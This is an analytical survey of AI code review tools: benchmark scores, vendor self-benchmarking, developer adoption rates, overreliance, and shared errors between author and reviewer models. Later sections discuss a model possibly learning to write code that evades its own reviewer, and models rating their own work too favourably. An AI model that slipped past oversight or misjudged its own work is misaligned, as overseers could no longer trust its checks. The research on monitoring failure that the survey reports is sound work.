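The following scores come from 20 March to 20 April 2026. F<sub>1</sub> gives precision and recall equal weight.

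| Tool | Precision | Recall | F<sub>1</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 76.1% | 46.9% | 58.0% |
| Greptile | 72.8% | 37.4% | 49.4% |
| Cursor | 68.5% | 34.5% | 45.9% |
| Codex | 67.4% | 33.7% | 45.0% |
| Gemini | 65.1% | 43.8% | 52.4% |
| Copilot | 60.9% | 33.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude | 59.1% | 45.8% | 51.6% |
| CodeRabbit | 55.4% | 49.9% | 52.5% |

Codex's high precision and low recall fit OpenAI's decision to post only serious problems. The Claude score is harder to connect to Code Review, the product described above. Anthropic had launched it only in March, as a preview for paying teams, so many of the scored reviews probably came from Anthropic's cheaper and simpler tools.

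Zhang and colleagues also had experts judge 150 comments without seeing how developers had responded. They judged that 61% of the comments identified real issues, and the tools they rated as more accurate tended to have higher precision on the benchmark. The precision scores therefore seem reasonably trustworthy for roughly ranking the tools, but the recall scores seem less so because they leave out bugs that everyone overlooked.

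The size of the change had the largest effect on scores. Average F<sub>1</sub> was nearly 28 points lower for changes of at least 1,000 lines than for changes of up to 50 lines, almost entirely because recall fell. The tools therefore missed a larger share of the problems in the changes that take people longest to read.

In a smaller part of the benchmark, every tool reviewed the same 50 pull requests, in which experts had labelled 136 issues. The median commercial tool had a precision of 44.5% and a recall of 46.7%. At least three tools independently raised each of 41 concerns that were not on the experts' list, so some of the apparent false alarms were probably real problems. All 20 tools missed the same six labelled issues.

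Zhang and colleagues used these 50 pull requests to test how much a tool's design matters. They built a basic reviewer with eleven specialised agents and ran it with three combinations of models. Each combination found 48 of the 136 issues, though not the same 48. Precision was about 16%, so adding specialists doesn't by itself make a reviewer precise. In a simpler design that read each change once, recall varied by about 15 points depending on the model, so better models can also make a large difference.

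*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) started from known bugs instead of developers' reactions. It traced bugs that open-source Python projects had later fixed back to the pull requests that introduced them. This gave 174 pull requests, each with a bug that had reached the main version. The best systems, built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of these bugs and nearly half of the high-severity ones.

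The bugs in this test are harder to find than typical bugs because they had escaped notice before the merge. However, the test is made easier by a language model having removed bugs that seemed impossible to detect from the code. Stronger models than those tested were available by the time the paper appeared in November 2026.

Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the known bugs, although language models rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that looked only at comment quality would probably overrate the tool. Pereira and colleagues recommend testing a tool on known bugs before relying on it, and using such tools to assist people rather than to decide what gets merged. They also found that having a model criticise and revise its own review improved bug detection and usefulness for all four models they tried.

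*The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a test-based benchmark from the National University of Singapore. Four agents together passed 41.5% of its tests, and Codex alone passed 20.1%. The paper nevertheless reports that 84% of the agents' comments were useful. On both benchmarks, the tools' main weakness was failing to mention problems.

### Why vendors win their own benchmarks

In *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*, Jai (2026) surveyed the benchmarks that review companies had published. Each company came first on its own benchmark. Jai works for DeepSource, which also sells a review tool and publishes a benchmark, and acknowledges this conflict of interest in the article.

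Greptile reported that its tool had found 82% of the bugs in 50 pull requests from five repositories. The tool scored 45% when a competitor, Augment, ran an evaluation on the same repositories. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since 82% on 50 bugs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 90%. Augment had expanded and corrected the list of bugs, so the two evaluations measured different things.

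A vendor that benchmarks its own tool can favour it without cheating. The vendor has to choose the repositories, decide what counts as a bug and set the rules for partial matches, and it will naturally base these choices on the same idea of good review that shaped its product.

The company Qodo, for example, had a language model insert 580 problems, including bugs and violations of coding rules, into 100 pull requests. Qodo's tool beat Anthropic's Code Review by 12 points of F<sub>1</sub>, mainly because it found more of the problems. Qodo used default settings for a fair comparison, but Anthropic's tool concentrates on serious bugs by default. Anthropic's tool also may not have treated the coding rules as instructions, because Qodo put them in `AGENTS.md`, whereas Anthropic's documentation names `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md` as the files that guide its reviews.

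The same pattern appears in research papers that introduce a tool. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports that its own system came first overall, with a precision of 25% to 38%, compared with 7% to 8% for Claude Code with two of the models tested. However, its system had a recall of 12% to 20%, lower than the 23% to 29% for those two Claude Code versions.

Even when studies measure developers' behaviour, the results depend on which pull requests are excluded. Zhao reports for Cursor, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, that developers resolved 78% of Bugbot's findings and 45% of Codex's. In *CodeReviewBench*, the two tools' precision differed by about one point. Both comparisons used public repositories and a language model as the judge. *CodeReviewBench* excludes pull requests in which no person did anything after the review. This probably explains part of the discrepancy between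 the two comparisons, because ignored pull requests can lower a tool's score even if nobody read its comments.

Vendors can still choose which metric to promote from an outside benchmark. In *CodeReviewBench*, 10 of 15 tools made the top five on at least one of five measures. Eisenkot (2026), in *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench*, announced that Baz led on precision when Martian launched the benchmark in February. Butler (2026), in *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark*, reported that Greptile led on both precision and F<sub>1</sub> by 30 July. Greptile's recall had risen from 37.4% in the spring to 50.6%, so the April table was already out of date.

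## What developers do with the tools' comments

Developers act on between under 1% and about three quarters of AI review comments, depending on the tool, the project and the counting method. The lowest rates come from early tools in public repositories. Several of the highest come from counting the comments that developers mark as dealt with, which they can do without changing any code.

Many developers now receive these comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit, the most installed code-review app on GitHub's marketplace, had more than 200,000 installations by March 2026. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company in October 2025. *BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes an internal tool that over 12,000 people use each week at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

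### What counts as acting on a comment

Suppose a tool comments that the path check from the first section lets users into `/safedir_private`, and proposes a corrected line. Researchers and vendors measure what happens next in several ways, and each can mislead:

| Measure | What counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed rate | The code later changes in a way that matches the comment | The author makes only part of the repair |
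| Adoption rate | The author uses the code that the tool proposed | The author fixes the bug in another way, which counts as a failure |
| Resolution rate | Somebody marks the discussion as resolved | The author closes the discussion and changes nothing |
| Outdated rate | The flagged lines change later | The author only reformats them |
| Reactions | Readers click thumbs up or thumbs down | Readers who ignore a bad comment leave no reaction |
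| Marked incorrect | A developer reports the finding as wrong | A developer skips a false alarm without reporting it |

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example of how a repair can go wrong after the comment appears closed. A program should reject every quantity of zero or less, and a reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The developer reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated but fixes nothing. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A third version moves the check into another function and correctly rejects both, but a later edit to that function makes the program accept zero again.

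In Alenezi's computer-generated histories, treating outdated lines as repairs wrongly counted the problem as fixed in 73% of the versions where it remained. Alenezi built the histories to contain partial and broken repairs, so this method may be much more accurate on real projects.

Even an accurate addressed rate doesn't measure how useful a comment was. A developer may reject a correct comment because the code is a throwaway prototype, or accept a nitpick because it takes ten seconds to fix. An accepted suggestion can also make the code worse. None of these measures includes the bugs the tool missed or the time people spent reading comments they rejected.

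### How often developers act in public projects

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied 16 AI review tools that run on GitHub Actions, GitHub's built-in automation service. They found 178 established repositories that had set up one of the tools, with 22,326 comments between them. The tool had never posted a comment in 37% of these repositories, so counting installations overstates use.

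To see which comments led to changes, the researchers narrowed the data to English comments on merged pull requests. This left 4,486 comments from the four most used tools. They also collected 1,166 comments that people wrote in the same repositories over the same periods. They used one language model to check whether each comment made a specific suggestion, and another to check whether later edits carried it out. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, this method correctly classified about 92% as addressed or not.

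| Reviewer | Comments | Without a specific suggestion | Addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 40.4% | 4.2% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 5.9% | 6.5% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (from CodeRabbit) | 713 | 22.9% | 19.2% |
| People | 1,166 | 19.6% | 60.0% |

Developers received about five comments from the best of these tools for every one that led to a change, and more than a hundred from the worst. The tools used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, often with little guidance. ChatGPT-CodeReview's standard prompt was just a request for a brief review, with any suggestions welcome. The researchers often saw tools with minimal prompts reply that they could not say much "without more context."

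Developers also adopt suggestions from more capable tools less often than those from human reviewers. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 public projects between 2022 and November 2025. They counted a tool as an AI agent only from the date its vendor announced that it could explore code and plan its own review. Among suggestions in a GitHub format that lets developers apply the proposed code directly, developers adopted 16.6% of the 88,011 from AI agents and 56.5% of the 25,673 from people.

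A suggestion counted as adopted only if the developer changed the same line, the new code resembled the suggestion more than the original, and the change survived until the merge. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions that had received a reply. In 24% of cases, the developer had fixed the problem differently. In another 11%, the developer claimed to have fixed it, but the researchers found no matching change. The tool may therefore have been useful in up to 35% of these cases.

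Human reviewers also proposed code less often than AI agents did, in 21% of the conversations they started compared with 57%. Some of the gap in adoption is probably because human reviewers propose code only when they are fairly sure of it.

The adopted AI suggestions added more code and complexity than the human ones. Zhong and colleagues measured cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program and rises by one with each added `if`. On average, each adopted AI suggestion raised a file's total complexity by 0.044, while each human one lowered it by 0.063. A hundred adopted AI suggestions would add about 24 lines of code on average, compared with about 9 for a hundred human ones.

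These effects are small, and some of the added complexity may be worthwhile. More than a third of the AI suggestions concerned defects, compared with 2% of the human ones, and fixing a defect often means adding a check. The effect also varied by tool, with Greptile's suggestions reducing complexity by about one path each.

A third study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), reported much higher figures because it counted any discussion that somebody had marked as resolved, which is an easier standard to meet. Across 54,713 comments in 341 popular Python repositories, the rate was 72.9% for GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

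Copilot's higher resolution rate doesn't establish that it is the better reviewer, because people readily resolve comments about surface matters such as documentation, formatting and names, which are easy to deal with. About 88% of the resolved comments from Codex and Cursor concerned functional defects, compared with 18% of Copilot's. Many of Copilot's concerned documentation or suggested another way to write the code. In the same data, comments that gave no explanation had the highest resolution rate, at 84%, and nearly nine in ten of these were about surface matters.

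The "unresolved" label can also be wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions that had received a reply. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment or dealt with the problem but had not marked the discussion as resolved.

### Why developers turn comments down

Replies show what developers think more clearly than clicks do. Lin and colleagues collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had received replies in 239 repositories, and used a language model to sort the replies into categories that people had developed by hand. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, asked a colleague about 7.3%, and rejected 56.3%.

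Only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in these repositories received a reply. Developers may fix the code without replying when they agree with a comment, or ignore the comment when they find it worthless. The 56.3% therefore can't be used as a rejection rate for all of the tool's comments, but the reasons people gave are informative.

In 58% of the rejections, the comment was invalid. Most of these were false alarms, and the rest were redundant or outside the scope of the pull request. In one false alarm, CodeRabbit gave a "critical" warning that a program would load pages forever. The developer replied that the loop ends when the server signals that there are no more pages.

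Of the false alarms, 43% came from misreading the code under review, another 43% from misunderstanding how the system was designed to behave, and only 10% from missing something in another file. Deployed tools try to address this last kind of mistake by searching the repository. Better search would help little with misread code, and it would help with misunderstood design only if somebody had written the design down.

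In the other 42% of rejections, the comment was technically valid but the developer didn't want the change. One developer declined to add error handling because the code was a prototype. Another preferred a repetitive set of tests to a shorter loop. These rejections may not have harmed the project, but the developers still had to read the comments.

Deliberate choices mattered even more in the discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read. Excluding comments that developers had accepted, 31% of the unresolved discussions concerned an intentional design decision and 19% an incorrect suggestion. Experienced contributors wrote 72% of the replies defending a design decision but about half of those pointing out a mistake. Newcomers can often see that a comment is wrong about the code but may not know that odd-looking code is intentional.

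The share of CodeRabbit's comments that developers accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month over the two years to September 2025. Among the rejected comments, the share that were invalid fell, while the share that were valid but unwanted rose.

### When no person comments

Some pull requests get comments only from a tool. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the vendor Qodo that 80% of pull requests get no human comments once AI review is switched on. People may still have read them, since a reviewer can approve a change without commenting.

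Chowdhury and colleagues compared outcomes in a public collection of pull requests from coding agents. They looked at those that had received comments but no formal verdict from a reviewer:

| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only review tools | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

They suggest that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. To test this, they searched the comments on the 98 abandoned, tool-only pull requests for words that signal a serious problem, such as a crash, a security flaw or poor performance. In 60% of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained such words.

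The evidence for this explanation is weak because the researchers did not score the comments on merged pull requests, which may have been just as noisy. GitHub's security-scanning bot was also the most common reviewer among the 98, so the sample isn't limited to general-purpose AI reviewers. A simpler explanation is that a human comment shows that somebody with an interest in the project has looked at the change. A pull request with only automated comments may be one that nobody wanted, regardless of the quality of the comments.

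### Results inside companies

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied the software division of Beko, a home appliance maker, where 238 people had access to a GPT-4 reviewer based on an open-source tool. The study covered 4,335 pull requests from three projects, 1,568 of them from after the tool was introduced. Beko does not sell review tools, but some of the researchers work there.

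Beko required authors to label what they had done with each comment. They labelled 73.8% of the tool's comments "resolved", which was supposed to mean they had carried out the suggestion. Beko introduced the labels only after the tool, so there is no earlier figure for human comments.

At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose by 42%, from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. The trend varied between projects, and the comparison was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. Pull requests also spend much of their time waiting, so people did not necessarily work 42% longer on each one. But pull request authors had more comments to answer and had to choose a label for each. Most of those surveyed saw a minor improvement in code quality. Beko seems to have gained somewhat better code but lost some speed, and the 73.8% resolution rate reflects only the improvement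 in code.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the tools that their figures describe. Trębacz and colleagues report that developers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, often with help from Codex. More than 80% of reactions to its comments are positive, but this counts only people who chose to react.

OpenAI reports that developers acted on 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written pull requests and 46% of those on pull requests written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both, but the gap could mean that it makes more mistakes on Codex's code, or that people put less effort into code they did not write. They also say that fewer merged changes have later needed bug fixes. That would be better evidence than any addressed rate, but they give no numbers.

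Anthropic reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before it introduced its tool. Authors are getting much more feedback, but a tool that made many unhelpful comments would also have raised the figure. In the company's best example, the tool flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer said they would not have caught the problem alone. A few such catches could justify many reviews that find nothing.

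Anthropic's engineers marked under 1% of findings as incorrect, which looks far better than CodeRabbit's record in public projects. Much of the difference may come from which comments are counted in the total. Developers rejected as invalid 33% of the CodeRabbit comments that received replies, but only 3% of all CodeRabbit comments in the same repositories. The 3% figure is calculated in roughly the same way as Anthropic's, and by that measure CodeRabbit also appears to be wrong very rarely.

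### The Linux kernel's AI reviewer

The developer of a tool that reviews Linux kernel code has published both its catch rate and its false-alarm rate. Kernel programmers send their changes, called patches, to public mailing lists. Gushchin (2026) announced the tool in March 2026 in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. It reviews every patch sent to the main list and several others. It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model, and Google, Gushchin's employer, pays for the computing.

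When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" line naming the change that introduced it. Gushchin used these lines to collect 1,000 recent bugs and tested whether Sashiko could find them. According to the announcement quoted in *The Sashiko patch-review system*, an LWN news item, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, and human reviewers had missed all 1,000.

Human reviewers had missed every bug in the test, because a bug caught in review never reaches the kernel and never needs a "Fixes:" line. The result therefore can't show whether the tool is better or worse than human reviewers. It does measure how many bugs the tool could catch after human review, which is more useful to a team that keeps its human reviewers. The tool also found a larger share of the bugs than the best systems did in a similar test on Python projects by Pereira and colleagues, where they found about a third,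 though the code and the models were different.

The false-alarm figure is less certain because it rests on limited manual checks. The project description for Sashiko puts the rate "well within 20% range" and says that most of these cases are a grey area. The rate's meaning depends on whether it is a share of findings or of clean patches. If at most one finding in five is false, the tool's comments are reliable enough to be worth reading for almost any serious bug. If the tool wrongly flags up to one clean patch in five, most of its warnings could be false, because few patches contain a serious bug.

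The reviews also vary from run to run. Sashiko may find a bug in a patch in one run and miss it in the next, so a review that reports no bugs is weak evidence that the patch is safe.

### Why the figures range so widely

The method of counting alone can move a tool's score by more than 20 points. Codex has had at least four ratings, including two from benchmarks described in the previous section:

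| Who counted | What counted as success | Codex's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, a competitor | A language model judged that the developer had resolved the finding | 45% |
| OpenAI, the seller | The author changed the code in response | 52.7% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8% |
| *CodeReviewBench* | The comment matched an issue that the developer addressed, in pull requests where a person did something after the review | 67.4% |

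Whether developers act on a tool's comments also depends on the setting. At Beko, 73.8% of comments from a GPT-4 tool were labelled as resolved. In the public repositories that Sun and colleagues studied, developers addressed 12.6% of the valid comments from tools in the GPT-4 family. The model can hardly explain such a large gap. Beko's employees work under shared rules and had to respond to every comment, whereas a volunteer on a public project may have switched a tool on as an experiment and stopped reading its comments. Beko's labels are also a more generous measure than a comparison of the code before and after.

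Developers address more of the same tool's comments when it runs on a newer model. They addressed 5.5% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's valid comments when it ran on GPT-3.5 and 16.4% when it ran on GPT-4. The data in these public studies end in 2025 or earlier, so they probably understate how well current tools perform.

Finally, a vendor can raise its tool's apparent success rate by posting fewer comments. Lin and colleagues trained small language models to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject. The best model identified 87% of the rejected comments, and 68% of the comments it flagged were rejected. If developers would reject 50 of 100 comments, a filter this accurate would remove about 44 of those 50, along with about 20 that developers would have welcomed. About 30 of the remaining 36 comments would be welcome, so the tool's apparent success rate would rise from 50% to over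 80%.

Many teams would welcome that trade because they would have only a third as many comments to read. But they would also lose two fifths of the useful comments, and the success rate would not reflect this loss.

### Which comments people act on

Whether developers act on a comment seems to depend less on its subject than on how concrete it is. Developers accepted 36.5% of CodeRabbit's comments about how the code works and 35.8% of those about how easy it is to maintain. In the data from Zhong and colleagues, developers adopted 16.7% of AI suggestions about defects and 16.8% of those about general improvements. Adoption was lower for suggestions about testing (7.6%) and effects on the wider system (6.5%).

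Sun and colleagues found that developers addressed 23% of valid AI comments that were more than half code, but 4% of those with no code. Developers also addressed a larger share of comments from tools that commented on particular lines than from tools that commented on a whole file. They addressed 12.8% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments when a developer had asked for the review, compared with 6.8% when it ran automatically.

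Developers addressed about 16% of valid AI comments on commits by authors with up to 124 earlier commits to the project, but 3% on commits by authors with more than about a thousand. The most experienced authors may make fewer mistakes, or may have less patience with a tool that doesn't know the project. Cynthia and colleagues found that experienced contributors accounted for 78% of the Copilot comments that authors resolved themselves. This may not contradict the lower rate, because the 78% is a share of all resolved comments and experienced contributors presumably open more pull requests.

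A tool can persuade an experienced developer by answering objections. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which CodeRabbit's older tool asked for a test that thinning out a set of measurements would keep its first and last timestamps. The developer refused, because thinning naturally drops some points. The tool replied that the data should still cover the same period. The developer agreed but pointed out that an exact comparison would fail because of rounding. The tool then proposed a test that allowed a difference of one sampling interval, and the developer added it. But in the data from Zhong and colleagues, more than 85% of the conversations that an AI agent started ended with its first comment.

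In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, a ready-made code suggestion was the strongest predictor that people would act on a comment. They acted on 75.5% of comments with one and 64.6% of those without. Still, all the features of a comment together predicted the outcome only slightly better than chance, so it must depend mostly on other things, perhaps the project or the person reading. Ready-made code surely helps partly because it clarifies the comment. But it also lets the code's author accept a change without working out the fix, which makes wrong suggestions easier to accept too.

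## Overreliance and the errors that author and reviewer models share

A review tool can post many useful comments and still leave a project less protected than before. People may check less once the tool has passed a change, and the tool's model may miss the same bugs as the model that wrote the code. An addressed rate doesn't measure either problem, because it covers only the comments the tool posted.

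### When a clean review ends the search

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety, when it is only one layer of defence. In her talk, Trębacz said OpenAI was already seeing people rely on the reviewer to verify code, though she thought the problem was still small. A respondent to Cihan and colleagues' survey at Beko worried that reviewers would assume "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

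The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes *automation bias* as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into two kinds. People make errors of commission when they follow bad advice, for instance by "fixing" correct code after a false alarm. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it, which is more likely after a clean review.

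How much damage this does depends on how good the tool is. Suppose that a person alone finds 50% of bugs and the tool finds 40%. If the person searches as well as before, they find half of what the tool missed, and together they find 70%. If the person stops searching, the total drops to 40%, which is worse than having no tool. In general, if the person alone finds a share *h* of the bugs and the tool finds a share *t*, the team only breaks even if the person still finds at least

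(*h* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

of the bugs that the tool missed. In this example that is about 17%. In the ChatGPT experiment by Tufano and colleagues, the break-even share was about 14%. Assisted reviewers found roughly one in seven of the problems ChatGPT had missed, so their weaker search cancelled out almost everything the tool contributed.

A tool that finds 70% of bugs would leave this team better off overall, even if the human reviewer stopped looking for them. But if the reviewer used to find bugs that appear only in a particular environment, and the tool rarely does, the team will miss more of those bugs even though it catches more in total.

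### What people do when the checks pass

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond when faulty code passes automated checks. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality, but they fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

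In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. In one task, the program should have subtracted refunds from a running total, but the agent's code ignored them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero. Across all tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they failed to recognise what it meant.

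A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a hidden defect came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people were in the second group, so this result is tentative. If it holds up, people using a tool that is usually right would see few failures to remind them to stay alert.

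The participants were responding to passing tests rather than to an AI review. Every task included the tests, so the experiment can't show how many more defects people would have found without them. The closest evidence from code review is the earlier experiment in which 385 participants judged suggested revisions, but it measured errors of commission.

Reviewers may also relax over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed coding agents' pull requests in public projects during 2025. They approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their line-specific comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise.

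Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the data better than well-earned trust, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. I would expect some of that anyway, since reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve. The agents also improved during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of how many bugs got through.

Some teams stop reading certain changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality.

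### When the reviewer misses what the author missed

Suppose a model writes a change with 10 bugs, and a review tool catches 70% of bugs in general. If the tool catches this model's bugs at the same rate, it finds seven and three remain. But the 70% may come from tests on code by many different authors. If the tool catches only 40% of the kind of bug this model makes, six remain.

The path check from the first section shows how this could happen. A model that wrongly treats `abspath` as following symbolic links will write the faulty check. A reviewer model with the same mistaken belief will find nothing wrong with it.

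The two problems are worst in combination. Suppose that a person finds half of whatever bugs are present when they look:

| Who checks the change | Bugs left if misses are independent | Bugs left if misses overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 5 | 5 |
| The tool, then a person who still searches | 1.5 | 3 |
| The tool alone | 3 | 6 |

Suppose a code change contains ten bugs, and a team reading the code would miss five. If the team stops reading because its tool catches 70% of bugs, it expects only three to remain. But if the tool tends to miss the same bugs as the model that wrote the code, it might catch only four and leave six. The tool would still appear to be working because it posted four correct findings.

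Language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

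Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This judge model marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A code reviewer fails in the same way when it passes a bug because it shares the author's misunderstanding.

Exam questions are only a rough guide to code, though. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a reviewer would miss an author's bug. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) is more relevant. It used different agents, models and programming languages to produce versions of the same program, and found that failures were concentrated in a few families of bug that recurred across apparently different versions.

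The overlap in mistakes is far from complete, however. CriticGPT found many of ChatGPT's bugs even though both models came from the same GPT-4 checkpoint. Asking a model to find faults in code can evidently bring out knowledge that it did not use when writing the code.

### Models that judge their own work

A model reviewing its own code may be too lenient, besides having the same gaps in knowledge as when it wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten frontier models on tasks that included judging code and approving pull requests. The models often rated work more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The effect was strongest for work they had just produced, and much weaker or absent for work by other models or people.

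This suggests that a coding agent should not review a change in the same conversation in which it wrote it. Starting a new conversation takes little effort, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that a model reviewing its own output scored only 1.5 points higher in a fresh session than in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

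Some models are much better at self-review than others. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) asked models to modernise old code and then judge whether the new version behaved the same way. In 262 cases it did not, and the models wrongly approved 31.7% of these. Five models missed almost none of their mistakes, while five others missed between 20% and 100%. One model changed the code's behaviour in 65% of its attempts but recognised every such mistake. Skill at writing code is a poor guide to skill at self-review, so a team would have to test the model it uses.

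In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 325 of whom finished it, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells a separate review tool and so benefits if people worry about this practice. The figure doesn't show whether the agents review in a fresh session or whether a person reads the code afterwards.

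In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code. But only 26% were very confident that they understood it as thoroughly as human-written code, and 58% said they understood its intent but not every detail. Most respondents (74%) said that a person always or usually verifies what the tool flags, which helps with false alarms but can't catch bugs the tool missed. Only 22% said their organisations track the defects that reach production, so many teams might not notice if more got through.

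### OpenAI's comparison of Codex-written and human-written code

At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues therefore watch for two dangers: that the reviewer loses its advantage over the author, and that the model learns to write code that slips past its own checks. They acknowledge that there is no clean way to measure this directly, so they compare the reviewer's comments on the two kinds of code:

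| Measure | Written entirely by Codex | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that receive comments | 36% | not reported |
| Comments that lead to a code change | 46% | 53% |
| Recall of known bugs | lower, and falls faster at small computing budgets | higher |

They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code, which suggests that "oversight is not being meaningfully weakened." They add that the two sets of pull requests may differ in other ways.

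Authors acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on Codex's code, so the comments were presumably not mostly useless. But the addressed rate is a very weak measure of shared errors, because it doesn't count the bugs the reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer catches seven of ten bugs in human-written code and four of ten in Codex's code, and authors act on half of its comments in both cases. The addressed rate is 50% for both, even though the reviewer misses twice as many bugs in Codex's code.

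The 36% comment rate on Codex's code is also inconclusive. Even if the rate for human-written code were known and higher, the difference could mean that Codex's code had fewer bugs or that the reviewer missed more of them.

The recall test bears more directly on the question and is less reassuring, because recall was lower on Codex's code. Shared errors would produce this result, but it could also mean that Codex's remaining bugs are harder to find, since Codex may already have avoided the easy ones. The test also covers only bugs that an earlier review model found, so it will understate the problem if successive models have the same blind spots.

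OpenAI's conclusion therefore seems stronger than its evidence. A better test would be to collect bugs that were found without the reviewer, such as through failures in live services, and count how many the reviewer had missed in each kind of code. The comparison would be fair only if the bugs were similarly hard to detect.

### Using a different model as the reviewer

The obvious remedy for shared errors is to have another company's model review the code. Song tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A third of the pieces were code, and the rest were tutorials and talk scripts. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

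Much of that gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, on the 29 pieces where Song could compare them. On the code alone, Claude in a fresh session had the highest average score, even though it had written the code. The errors were planted, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model finds mistakes it makes naturally.

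*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes that a model made naturally. One model wrote a solution to each of 116 programming problems, and a reviewer that could not run the code then kept or rewrote each solution.

| Writer | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
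| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed solutions and broke six good ones, so self-review helped it considerably. When it reviewed Claude's work, it repaired three solutions and broke 13. Review by a different model helped only when the reviewer was the stronger of the two. Even then, the pair solved slightly fewer problems than Claude alone, at about twice the cost.

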